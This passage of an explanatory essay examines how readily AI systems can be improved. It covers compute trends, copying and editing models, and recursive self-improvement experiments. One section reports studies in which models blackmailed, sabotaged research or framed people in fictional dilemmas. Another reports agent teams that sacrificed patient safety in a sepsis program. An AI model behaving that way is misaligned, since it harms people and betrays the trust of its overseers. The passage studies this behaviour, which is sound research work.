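| 10^17 | Carlsmith, high end | 100 | 70 kilowatts | 200,000 |
| 10^18 | Simulating the firing of neurons | 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 20,000 |
| 10^22 | Simulating their electrical behaviour in detail | 10 million | 7 gigawatts | 2 |
| 10^25 | Simulating their chemistry too | 10 billion | 7 terawatts | None |

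An H100 is already more efficient than a brain at the low end of Carlsmith's range, but uses 3,500 times as much power for the same work at the high end. Seven gigawatts is New Zealand's peak electricity demand, according to Epoch AI. The two largest estimates exceed the limit set by Landauer's principle, so they are better read as the computation needed to imitate a brain's biology on a computer than as the amount of useful computation a brain does.

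Carlsmith warns that to match a person, a computer would also need enough memory, fast enough access to it, and the right software, which may be very hard to create. He also suspects that the experts who agreed to talk leaned towards lower estimates. But the estimates overlap with the capacity of machines that companies already own, so a shortage of raw computation is probably not what separates today's AI from the brain.

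The brain's other great strength is learning from little data. A child who hears 30,000 words a day has heard about 200 million by the age of 18, while developers train language models on trillions. In Carlsmith's example, the Go program AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself during training. A person playing ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems improve with experience. The results in July 2026 suggested that they struggle to do so.

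Part of the explanation may be that evolution has already shaped a child's brain before the child starts learning, while a network starts training with random weights. Bostrom notes that people seem to have evolved dedicated brain circuits for seeing, using language and dealing with other people.

The brain's efficiency may be a sign that AI has low recalcitrance. The brain proves that a physical system can produce human intelligence with 20 watts and a few hundred million words, so AI must still have a lot of room to improve. Hardware is already becoming more efficient. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 system runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its older H200 system. But knowing that a better design exists doesn't help much in finding it. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for well over a century and can't yet explain how it learns so much from so little data.

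### What more computing power has bought

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the total capacity of the world's AI hardware had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Quarterly sales of capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they aren't statistically significant. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity will eventually slow to the same rate. The record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, even though a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

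These totals count the operations that chips can theoretically do. Useful capacity can grow faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows that in the year to November 2026, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Better algorithms add to the effect of better hardware. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), multiplies yearly gains of 1.5-fold from cheaper computation, 2.5-fold from higher spending and 3-fold from algorithms to get about 11, which it rounds down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". The report estimates that even if spending stopped growing, the cost of a fixed piece of AI work would fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years, whereas no method of raising human intelligence has become cheaper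 at a comparable rate.

The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, while the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year. If both trends continue, a gain of 14 points will come with 5 times as much training compute as now, a gain of 28 points with 25 times as much, and a gain of 42 points with 125 times as much.

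The index can't show how hard AI is to improve. Like a chess rating, it might rise by equal amounts each time ability multiplies. Genewein and colleagues think that rising effective compute could produce linear growth in capability, exponential growth or anything in between. Compute also isn't the only cause of the index's rise. Models that don't reason at length before answering improved by only 6 points a year, so the switch to lengthy reasoning seems to have more than doubled the pace.

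Even so, each equal step on this scale has required multiplying the compute. A computer has no skull to limit its growth, but developers still have to pay for the chips. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training leading models has been rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a developer who spends $1 billion on a training run today would need to spend about $43 billion in three years to stay on the trend.

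## Copying, editing and sharing what a machine has learned

Bostrom's list, which AI Impacts reprints, gives digital minds five software advantages. They could be easily edited and copied, and the copies could pursue a single goal without conflict, exchange memories as files, and receive new built-in abilities for subjects such as programming. Sotala added in 2012 that nearly all of these advantages, apart from copying, depend on how easy the minds are to modify. That caveat concerned hypothetical machines, but it applies well to today's neural networks. They are trivial to copy, but nobody yet understands a large one well enough to redesign it part by part.

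### Why copying matters most

A developer can copy a model's weights as fast as the network allows, and the copy starts with everything the original learned. Bostrom contrasts this with children, who are born helpless and inherit none of their parents' knowledge. Sotala cites a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 to raise an American child to 18, whereas another copy of a model costs only the hardware to run it.

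Besides adding workers, copying lowers recalcitrance by making it easier to find out whether a change is an improvement. A developer can copy a model twice, change one copy and give both the same test. The developer can then delete the altered copy and go back to the old weights if the change did harm, or load the new weights onto every machine that runs the model if it helped. Sotala imagined a digital mind testing changes on thousands or even millions of copies of itself.

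### Testing one change on people and on a model

Gwern Branwen's guess that creatine might add three IQ points makes a good example, because testing it wouldn't require surgery or a new generation. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so two small groups of volunteers could easily differ by several points before anybody takes anything. A trial needs enough people for those differences to average out. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of three points, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, each group needs

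n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15/3)² ≈ 392 people

The trial would need about 780 volunteers, half of them on a placebo, and probably months of doses and tests. If the true gain were only one point, it would need nine times as many people. For a treatment that acts on a growing brain, the researchers would also have to wait about two decades.

Two copies of a model start out identical, so there are no such differences to average out. Suppose a developer alters one copy and gives both the same 1,000 questions. The altered copy gets 80 right that the original got wrong, and 40 wrong that the original got right, for a net gain of four percentage points. If the change made no difference, those 120 questions should split about evenly. An 80 to 40 split is more than three and a half standard deviations from even, so the developer can be fairly confident of the gain after a single test.

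The training can also be quick. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train bad behaviour, such as deception or flattery, out of a model. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, checked the scores and tried again. At that rate, a hundred trials take about two days on one chip, while a hundred human trials the size of the creatine trial would need about 78,000 volunteers.

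This comparison slightly overstates how easy models are to improve. Training involves chance, so a careful researcher repeats it several times before trusting a small gain. Half an hour is also only enough time to adjust a finished model. Testing a change to how a leading model learns from scratch can take months at full size. Developers therefore test on small models first, which helps only if the results carry over to large ones. Chen and colleagues found that the best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

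Undoing a change is easy too, but somebody has to notice the harm first. In April 2025 an update led ChatGPT to flatter its users excessively and encourage impulsive decisions. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, a blog post from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, notes that OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem and that it came to light through users' reports. OpenAI then restored the earlier version within days, whereas a school cannot return children to how they were before a bad curriculum.

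### Writing to weights that nobody can read

Bostrom's example of editability was a brain simulated on a computer. A researcher could add neurons to one region, or make them fire more readily, and see what happened. Neural networks allow this kind of experiment, since a developer can set any weight to any value. But it is hard to know which weights to change, because the effect of each one depends on billions of others. Developers therefore rarely edit weights by hand. They train the model instead, so they control what the model is trained on but only indirectly control what changes inside it.

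Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports that in November 2026 researchers at MIT had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directly edit the weights of a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, without any training. Astra changed about 130,000 of the model's 800 million weights (0.016%), and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

The gain is less impressive than it looks. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) explains that the original model repeated itself until it ran out of space on 93% of the problems, and that the edit cut this to 33%. The unedited model already scores 44 to 52% in its default setting, with its long reasoning mode switched off. On a second small model, which rarely gets stuck in loops, Astra's edits raised the score from 6.8% to 7.7% at most. It is remarkable that one AI system found and repaired a fault in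 another by rewriting its weights, but there is little sign yet that direct editing can make a model more intelligent.

Even a single fact is awkward to edit. Researchers can find weights that help a model answer "Paris" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, and change them so that it answers "Rome". But many other answers depend on the tower's location, such as how to get there from Berlin, and the edit may leave some of them unchanged.

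### Training a model's character

Some of the best evidence on how training changes a model comes from attempts to improve its character. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained copies of an older Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4, on different material. They then measured how often each copy misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

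| Training material | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI reasoning about its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advising people on their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right behaviour, in situations almost identical to the test, barely reduced the misbehaviour. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a human user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, nearly eliminated it. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the last step in producing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for it, the rate of misbehaviour went back up to 19%.

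These are controlled trials on copies, and they worked as Sotala hoped, identifying an effective method without anyone knowing in advance that it would work. Kutasov and colleagues say that they don't fully understand why several of their methods succeed, and that this limits their ability to predict what the methods will do in new settings.

More worryingly, a change can improve the test score and little else. Models trained on close imitations of the test dilemmas behaved well on the test but hardly improved on separate, broader audits. The training on advice carried over better, as did training on documents about Anthropic's principles combined with stories about AIs behaving admirably. In one set of experiments, this combination reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

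Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less encouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many kinds of training and reported which ones generalized, while Lindsey describes what often happens.

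The effect of training also depends on what the model learned before. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different sets of documents about the values each was meant to have, then gave both identical training in how to behave. The models could end up with different values. A developer therefore can't assume that a training method that worked on last year's model will have the same effect on this year's, and has to repeat at least some of the trials.

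### Predicting the effect of a change

A developer who understood a network well could predict the effect of a change without testing it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, have sought that understanding for years, but two of the leading teams have recently scaled back their ambitions. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's team has shifted over the past year from trying to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks to work that could help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

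Researchers have partial tools, such as the Jacobian lens, which picks out concepts that a model represents partway through its computation, before it has written anything. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably shows the intermediate ideas a model uses in its reasoning. But a tool that shows what a model is computing now doesn't necessarily show how it will behave after a week of training on something new.

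Nick Cammarata of Goodfire is much more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the long-held view that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons was mostly a misreading, caused by flawed early networks and weak tools. A famous example was a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable. From preliminary checks of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function and only 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

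If that holds up, it should make AI systems much easier to edit. But Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis. In a sympathetic forum reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished designs. Knowing what each neuron does would also be only a start. Sotala mentions Richard Loosemore's argument that the behaviour of a whole mind may not follow in any simple way from the behaviour of its parts. In that case, Sotala writes, minds could still improve themselves by systematically exploring related designs, but more slowly. AI research today works in much the same way.

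Opaque weights therefore make AI systems harder to improve, because developers have to run an experiment where a bridge engineer could do a calculation. But brains are just as opaque, and people can't make up for it by testing thousands of copies of a brain, as developers can with a model.

### Passing on what one copy has learned

Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program synchronising their databases, so that each knew whatever any of them had learned in the past hour. The weights of today's agents normally stay fixed, so what an agent learns on the job is in its context, the text it is currently working with. It can write notes that every copy of the model can read, but each copy has to spend time and computing power reading them. People share what they know in much the same way, but more slowly.

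Getting new knowledge into the weights takes more work. Suppose two copies of a model each train on different material, and the goal is one model that knows both. The simplest method, called merging, is to average their weights. It can work well when the copies started from the same weights and haven't moved far from them. But if learning chemistry moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.60 and learning law moved it to 0.40, the average is 0.50, which cancels both changes. Models trained separately from scratch are even harder to merge, because a given neuron in one has no counterpart in the other. Bostrom anticipated this problem, warning that direct memory transfer needs a standard format that not all machine minds would share.

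Distillation avoids the problem by training one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher), so their internal formats don't have to match. Kutasov and colleagues used a version of this in which they gave a model extra instructions about thinking through its values, collected its answers, removed the instructions and trained on the remaining text. Behaviour that had depended on a written instruction became part of the weights. However, the student has to go through training, and it can learn only what appears in the teacher's output.

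New training can also damage old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, because a network uses the same weights for many things. Developers guard against it by mixing old material in with the new and retesting the old skills. Recent evidence is fairly reassuring. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that the AI agents in the study by Chen and colleagues fixed all ten kinds of bad behaviour without degrading the models' capabilities. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of their character training survived a later round of reinforcement learning. These were light adjustments, so a model that had to learn a large new field might lose more.

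Once a developer has a better set of weights, every copy can easily switch to the new file. This is the part of Bostrom's vision that works today. But sharing a file doesn't let a billion copies each learn something different and combine what they learned within an hour.

### Teams of copies

Human groups waste a lot of effort because their members want different things. Sotala describes the classic problem that people are tempted to leave work to others when everybody benefits from the result and one person's contribution hardly affects it. Bostrom expected a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, to avoid such problems.

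Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested something close to a copy clan in *Aligning AI Teams*, a follow-up to *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They gave the same software project to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model and working towards the same goals. One project was a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% would cost $108,000, more than the $100,000 allowed for everyone. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents would sacrifice.

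Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. Two less capable models had gaps of one and five points. But more capable models did not consistently have larger gaps. On a second project, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

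The agents in teams mostly stuck to their own part of the job. They were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real data, and less likely to fix it when they saw that it would harm patients. On average across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher on safety than a team. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to four points. These behaviors explained less of the safety gap for the news recommender.

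Bostrom seems to have been right that copies needn't have conflicting interests, but wrong to expect this to remove coordination problems. The agents shared goals and weights, but each worked in a separate context on one piece of the project, so they saw different information. Group chats and reviews of each other's work didn't reliably help. It did help to appoint one agent to be responsible for the safety of the whole system and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. These changes are easy to make, though all the models tested were Anthropic's.

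Being identical can also make it harder for copies to coordinate. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests sensibly. Groups running Google's Gemini completed 5.5 jobs on average when every agent saw the same number in its instructions, and 7.25 when each agent saw a different number. The total demand for the most popular resource hardly changed, but the agents no longer all made the same choice at once. Copies need somebody to introduce the kind of variety that a group of people already has.

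A clan of copies is in a harder position when the copies serve different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent acting for a whole group of users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The users had to share something but wanted different things from it. The table gives results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as a percentage of the best possible outcome, except for the clinic, where it gives the share of urgent patients booked in time without another patient losing out.

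| What the users shared | One agent for everyone | One agent each | Team after the best fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for computing | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent, for 4 or 8 users |
| A queue for changes to software | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| A clinic's calendar | 84% | 71% | 95% |

These results don't count against copy clans, because the agents had no common goal. They show that running the same model doesn't produce cooperation by itself. In the contest over computing, many agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Teams sometimes failed even when they had the information they needed. In the clinic, when facts about a patient arrived over several calls, some agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of the cases where Opus 5's team missed the deadline. The fixes were again organisational, such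 as a team leader, a clear order of priorities or firmer instructions about booking. A company can give such instructions to every copy at once, which is much easier than changing the habits of a human workforce.

### New modules, and how much of the list holds today

The last advantage Bostrom lists is that a digital mind could have dedicated modules for engineering or business strategy, as the brain has for sight. Sotala describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex" that would perceive the structure of a program as directly as people see colours. He also notes that a module for designing other modules would be especially valuable.

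Developers have added sight to language models by attaching a network that processes images and training the two together, but models became excellent programmers through large amounts of training, without anyone designing a special part for it. The closest thing to a detachable module in recent work is a method that Anthropic describes in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, which confines potentially dangerous knowledge to parts of a model that its owner can switch on or off. The developer has to plan for this before training the model, so the method can't move a skill from one finished model to another.

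Copying therefore works today as fully as Bostrom described, and it makes changes easy to test, easy to reverse and instant to distribute. A group of copies can share a goal, but it needs management, as people do. Editing a mind by design, pooling separate memories and plugging in new skills are still mostly hypothetical, because they require a machine that somebody understands. The machines of 2026 are easier to improve than brains mainly because failed changes waste little and are easy to undo. If interpretability succeeded, developers could avoid many of those failures, and recalcitrance could fall a good deal further.

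## The ways an AI system can improve itself

Developers can easily test a change to a model and discard it if it fails, so they can have an AI do this work. One system proposes a change, a test scores the result, and the change stays if the score rises. Researchers have built many such loops. They differ mainly in which part of the system the AI may change, and that choice largely determines how long each round takes and how much the system can improve.

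### Better systems and better improvers

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) distinguishes self-modification, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. Some computer viruses modify themselves to escape detection, without getting better at anything. Self-improving software gets better at its task, but keeps the same basic design, and its gains soon shrink. Recursively self-improving software also gets better at improving itself. This definition of recursive self-improvement is much narrower than Ord's, and Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015.

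Yampolskiy's example of shrinking gains is a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. If someone runs it on its own code, it might become 20% more efficient the first time and 3% the second, then stop improving after a few more passes. The faster version still applies the same rules, so it finds nothing new to fix.

Most current work resembles this program. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers by what the system improves. Of these, 393 are about improving a system in use, such as its answers or scaffolds, 340 about training on self-generated material, 318 about better ways of judging results, and 139 about automated AI research. The other 60 cover theory, limits and safety. In nearly all the papers, a program scores the changes against a fixed standard and people review the outcome, which Chen, Wang and Qu call bounded self-refinement.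 In open-ended self-improvement, a system would also change its own methods of improvement or its definition of "better".

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses "improver" for whatever proposes, tests, selects and applies changes to a system. An improver that never changes can still produce a long series of better systems.

| What the AI changes | What goes in | What the AI does | What comes out | Time for one round | What stays fixed |
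|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its answer | A draft | Criticises and revises it | A better draft | Seconds to minutes | The whole system |
| The scaffold | The agent's code and test results | Rewrites the code | Better tools, prompts and search | 2 to 8 hours | The model's weights |
| The weights, using self-made data | Texts, or tasks with checkable answers | Writes material and trains on it | New weights | Minutes to hours for a small model | The training method |
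| The training method or architecture | An untuned model, data and chips | Designs and runs experiments | A training recipe and a better model | About 2 hours for a small model, months for a leading one | Usually the tests and the AI doing the research |
| Low-level code | A program and a way to score it | Tries many rewrites | A faster program that does the same job | Days | The calculation that the program performs |
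| Chips | A circuit design | Simplifies the circuit | A more efficient chip | Days to design, probably over a year to reach use | How factories make chips |

### Answers and scaffolds

In the shortest self-improvement loop, a system changes only its answer. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model criticises and revises its own drafts, stopped helping after a few rounds. Models of that period also struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside information, and sometimes made it worse. Developers have since trained models to correct themselves, so newer models are probably less limited in this way. But revising an answer doesn't change the system itself, so it doesn't make the next task any easier.

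An AI system can make lasting changes to itself by rewriting its scaffold. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025), a coding agent repeatedly rewrote its own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that changes itself only after proving the change will help. The Darwin version runs tests instead.

The Darwin Gödel Machine started with a single agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring high scorers with few descendants. That agent read the logs of its own tests, chose a feature to add and wrote it into its own code. The system then tested the new version on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs. Eighty rounds took about two weeks, and the best score rose from 20% to 50%. By then the agents could edit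 part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and they made several attempts at a task before picking the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent wrote every change. Its gains tapered off quickly, which suggests that agents better at coding were also better at improving agents. A high score wasn't a reliable sign of potential, though, since the line leading to the best agent included two versions that scored worse than their parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by all its descendants.

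*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) reports a more thoroughly tested result. One agent rewrote the code of another that does AI research, such as training models and designing algorithms, and kept a rewrite only if it did better on data that the research agent never saw. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. These seven raised the research agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco AI had developed over two years. One useful change gave the model a short summary of its earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts about fifty times shorter on some tasks and left more of the budget for new attempts.

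Weco's human-developed agent did the rewriting, so the result doesn't mean that AI did two years' work in eight days. Successful changes also became rarer. Two of the first six rewrites succeeded, but the next five successes took 79 more attempts. Two repeat runs found only two and four improvements, respectively.

Ord estimated that one cycle of the scaffold loop takes seconds. In both of these experiments a cycle took hours, presumably because every new version had to complete a long set of tests.

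### Training on self-made data

A scaffold can only make better use of what a model already knows. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a system that lets a model add to its knowledge by writing its own study notes. The model reads a passage, writes down what follows from it and trains on these notes. It then answers questions without seeing the passage. The researchers rewarded the notes that led to the best answers, so the model learned to write more useful ones. Accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, and the notes worked better than ones from GPT-4.1, a stronger model.

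In a second experiment, the model chose how to vary the examples in a visual puzzle and which training settings to use. Its success rate on new puzzles was 72.5%, up from 20% before it had learned to make these choices. But there were only eight test puzzles, and the researchers had picked ones that the model could solve with the right training. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) explains that SEAL chooses only the data and settings and can't change the procedure that updates its weights.

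*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a small model trained over several rounds on tasks it wrote itself. A program that runs code supplied the correct answers, and after each round the newly trained model wrote the next set of tasks. The researchers ran the whole process three times and tested every generation on 889 questions that the original model could not answer.

| Generation | Correct answers in the three runs | Total | Gain over the previous generation |
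|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38, 31 and 34 | 103 | 103 |
| 2 | 60, 63 and 49 | 172 | 69 |
| 3 | 67, 83 and 59 | 209 | 37 |

The gain shrank with each generation, partly because of forgetting. The third generation got 103 questions right that the second had missed, but missed 66 that the second had got right. Even then, the models were answering only about 8% of the questions.

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) describes several other studies in which gains stalled or reversed over many rounds of training. Once a model has learned what it can from its data, more training mostly teaches it to imitate itself. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) reports that performance collapsed irreversibly when researchers removed the filter on self-made tasks, regardless of how they designed the rewards.

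Training data that an AI system makes for itself doesn't have to run out. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) had a system search for computer programs whose output made useful training material. The model never trained on natural data, yet it got steadily better at predicting natural data as the researchers used more computing power. This was an early proof of concept, but it suggests that a loop that keeps finding new kinds of material may go on for much longer than one that keeps reusing the same kind.

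### Agents that run the training

In the strongest experiments of 2026, agents chose the training method as well as the data. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 a small model that had gone through only its initial training. Each copy had eight GPUs, and they worked together to raise the model's average score on six kinds of task. They could use public data but no other models, and nobody gave them research advice. In 104 hours they raised the score from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 of a finished version released by the model's maker.

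The agents mostly combined known methods and fixed problems they found. One agent noticed that its model got stuck repeating itself when it always chose the most likely next word, which most of the tests required. In training, the model chose words with some randomness, which rarely caused loops, so the training didn't fix them. The agent switched off the randomness for a quarter of the practice answers and rebuilt the set of practice problems. Its model's score rose from 49.7 to 57.3, and the other three agents were using the change within hours.

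A typical reinforcement-learning job took 1.6 hours, and a full test took another 26 minutes. The score reached 60 within the first day, but the agents needed three more days to add about seven points. Each additional point also cost more, according to Zhou and colleagues' figures for GPU time and running the agents.

| Rise in score | Total cost by the end | Cost of each extra point |
|---|---|---|
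| From 16 to 50 | $1,100 | About $32 |
| From 50 to 60 | $2,400 | About $130 |
| From 60 to 66 | $10,300 | About $1,300 |

This is close to a direct measurement of recalcitrance, and it rose about fortyfold in four days. The scale probably explains part of the rise, since the questions still unsolved late in a test tend to be the hardest. The agents also narrowed their options early. Within an hour, all four had chosen the same main source of training data, and in the last two days they only merged and retrained versions of the same model. They tried other data twice, but got lower scores and stopped trying it.

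In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger contest in which ten AI models, acting as agents, each trained the same 30-billion-weight model for six days. GPT-6 Astra did best, closing 76% of the gap between the starting model and its maker's finished version. In a second round, each agent had three more days and could use votes from people who had compared its model with others. The median model closed only another 2% of the gap on benchmarks, though eight of the ten moved closer to the maker's version in people's ratings. A model with the median gain in those ratings would win about 54% of votes against a previously equal opponent. But the agents used only 57% of their computing time in the second round, so they may have stopped before reaching the limit of what they could improve.

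*RSIBench-Data* (2026) also found that agents which revise only the training data don't improve consistently from one round to the next.

These experiments refined small models after their initial training. To test a new architecture, an agent would have to train a model from scratch, which takes much longer. The improved model also didn't do the next round of research. Claude Opus 5.5 made a small model much better, but its own weights didn't change.

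### Faster code and better chips

AI can also speed up the computation used to train and run models. With Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a person supplies a program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini models suggest changes, and AlphaEvolve runs each new version and builds on the promising ones. It sped up one kernel, a small routine that does a key calculation on the chip, by 23%. Such work takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

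The faster kernel cut the training time of Gemini, the model inside AlphaEvolve, by 1%, so AlphaEvolve slightly sped up its own development. The kernel's speedup and the 1% saving together imply that the kernel had taken up about 5% of the training time, which is the most that speeding it up could save. To save more, AlphaEvolve has to improve other code.

AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google put the new design into an upcoming AI chip. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of chips. In two days, the system found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fastest memory, which had previously taken people months. But a better chip design is only useful once the chip has been made. In May 2026, a year after announcing the first chip with an AlphaEvolve circuit, Google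 was still describing such chips as "next-generation", so this loop probably takes more than a year.

### Does the improver get better?

A series of better systems doesn't prove that the improver is getting better. To test this, researchers can give the old and new improvers the same starting system and the same budget, then compare what they produce. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 114 studies of self-improvement, 26 of which claimed a better improver. Most of those 26 reported some relevant comparison, but only four used the same starting system and budget. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with an unchanging improver is weaker evidence, because the two improvers were soon working on different agents.

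Srikanth and colleagues directly compared the best agent from the first 50 rewrites with Weco's human-developed agent by having each continue the rewriting. Over three runs of 50 steps per agent, the average scores were 0.780 with the self-improved agent and 0.782 with the human-developed one. The self-improved agent got near its final score in about 20 steps instead of 40, but with so few runs, this could easily be chance.

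MetaRSI-v1, a system Liu and colleagues describe in their survey, provides more encouraging evidence. In its second round, it gained 7.2 points with an updated improver and 4.9 without the update. Over five rounds, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. The comparison leaves out the resources used to update the improver, so the real advantage is smaller. More importantly, the gains shrank from round to round with or without the update.

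### Do the gains carry over?

A loop can also raise its score by exploiting the quirks of one test or one model, but the Darwin Gödel Machine made improvements that carried over to other models and another test. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model inside its best agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent using the same model. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the gain was smaller, from 23% to 33%. The best agent also scored 28.9% on a programming test that had not been used in its development, up from 14.2%.

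Srikanth and colleagues tested their final agent on four benchmarks that they hadn't used to select it, including one about weather forecasting. The final agent matched or beat Weco's agent on all four. But a version from halfway through the run did better than the final agent on two of them, so some of the later progress was probably specific to the benchmarks used for selection.

In the Athanor experiment, the small model's average score also rose on six tests that the agents didn't know about, from 9.2 to 48.2, almost the same as the maker's version (47.9). The agents' model was better than the maker's at tasks with many steps but much worse at logic puzzles, where it scored 62.5 and the maker's version scored 77.7. Nobody has yet tried the same training recipe on a larger model or a different family of models.

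Overall, the gains carried over better than a sceptic might have expected, but these systems are among the more carefully tested. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, and only 60% of those studies tested the improved system on tasks that had not been used to select it.

### What the loops show about recalcitrance

AI systems are easier to improve where a computer can score the result quickly and exactly. A program can time a kernel in seconds, whereas Huang and colleagues needed four days and about 1,300 valid votes to find out which of ten models people preferred. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports that 69% of 45 self-improving systems work towards a target that a machine can check, such as a set of software tests. Published results therefore come mostly from the areas where improvement is easiest, and they probably make AI look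 easier to improve than it is in areas that depend on taste or judgement.

Recalcitrance rises as a loop runs out of ways to improve the one component it is allowed to change, but the system as a whole may still have a lot of room to improve. In the Athanor experiment, the agents levelled off at 67. The small model's maker has released a version that reasons at length, and it scores 80.5 on the same tests. The maker could train its models on the output of larger ones, which Zhou and colleagues didn't allow. The agents therefore ran out of ideas and permitted resources well before the small model reached its limit.

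When one component of an AI system becomes hard to improve further, changing another can make progress easier again. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved 50% of its tasks after eighty rounds of work on its scaffold. Switching to a newer model then added almost ten percentage points without any further work on the scaffold. A company that works on scaffolds, data, training methods, code and chips at the same time could therefore make steady progress even as the gains from each one slow, as long as it keeps finding new things to change.

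## Checking and trusting a changed system

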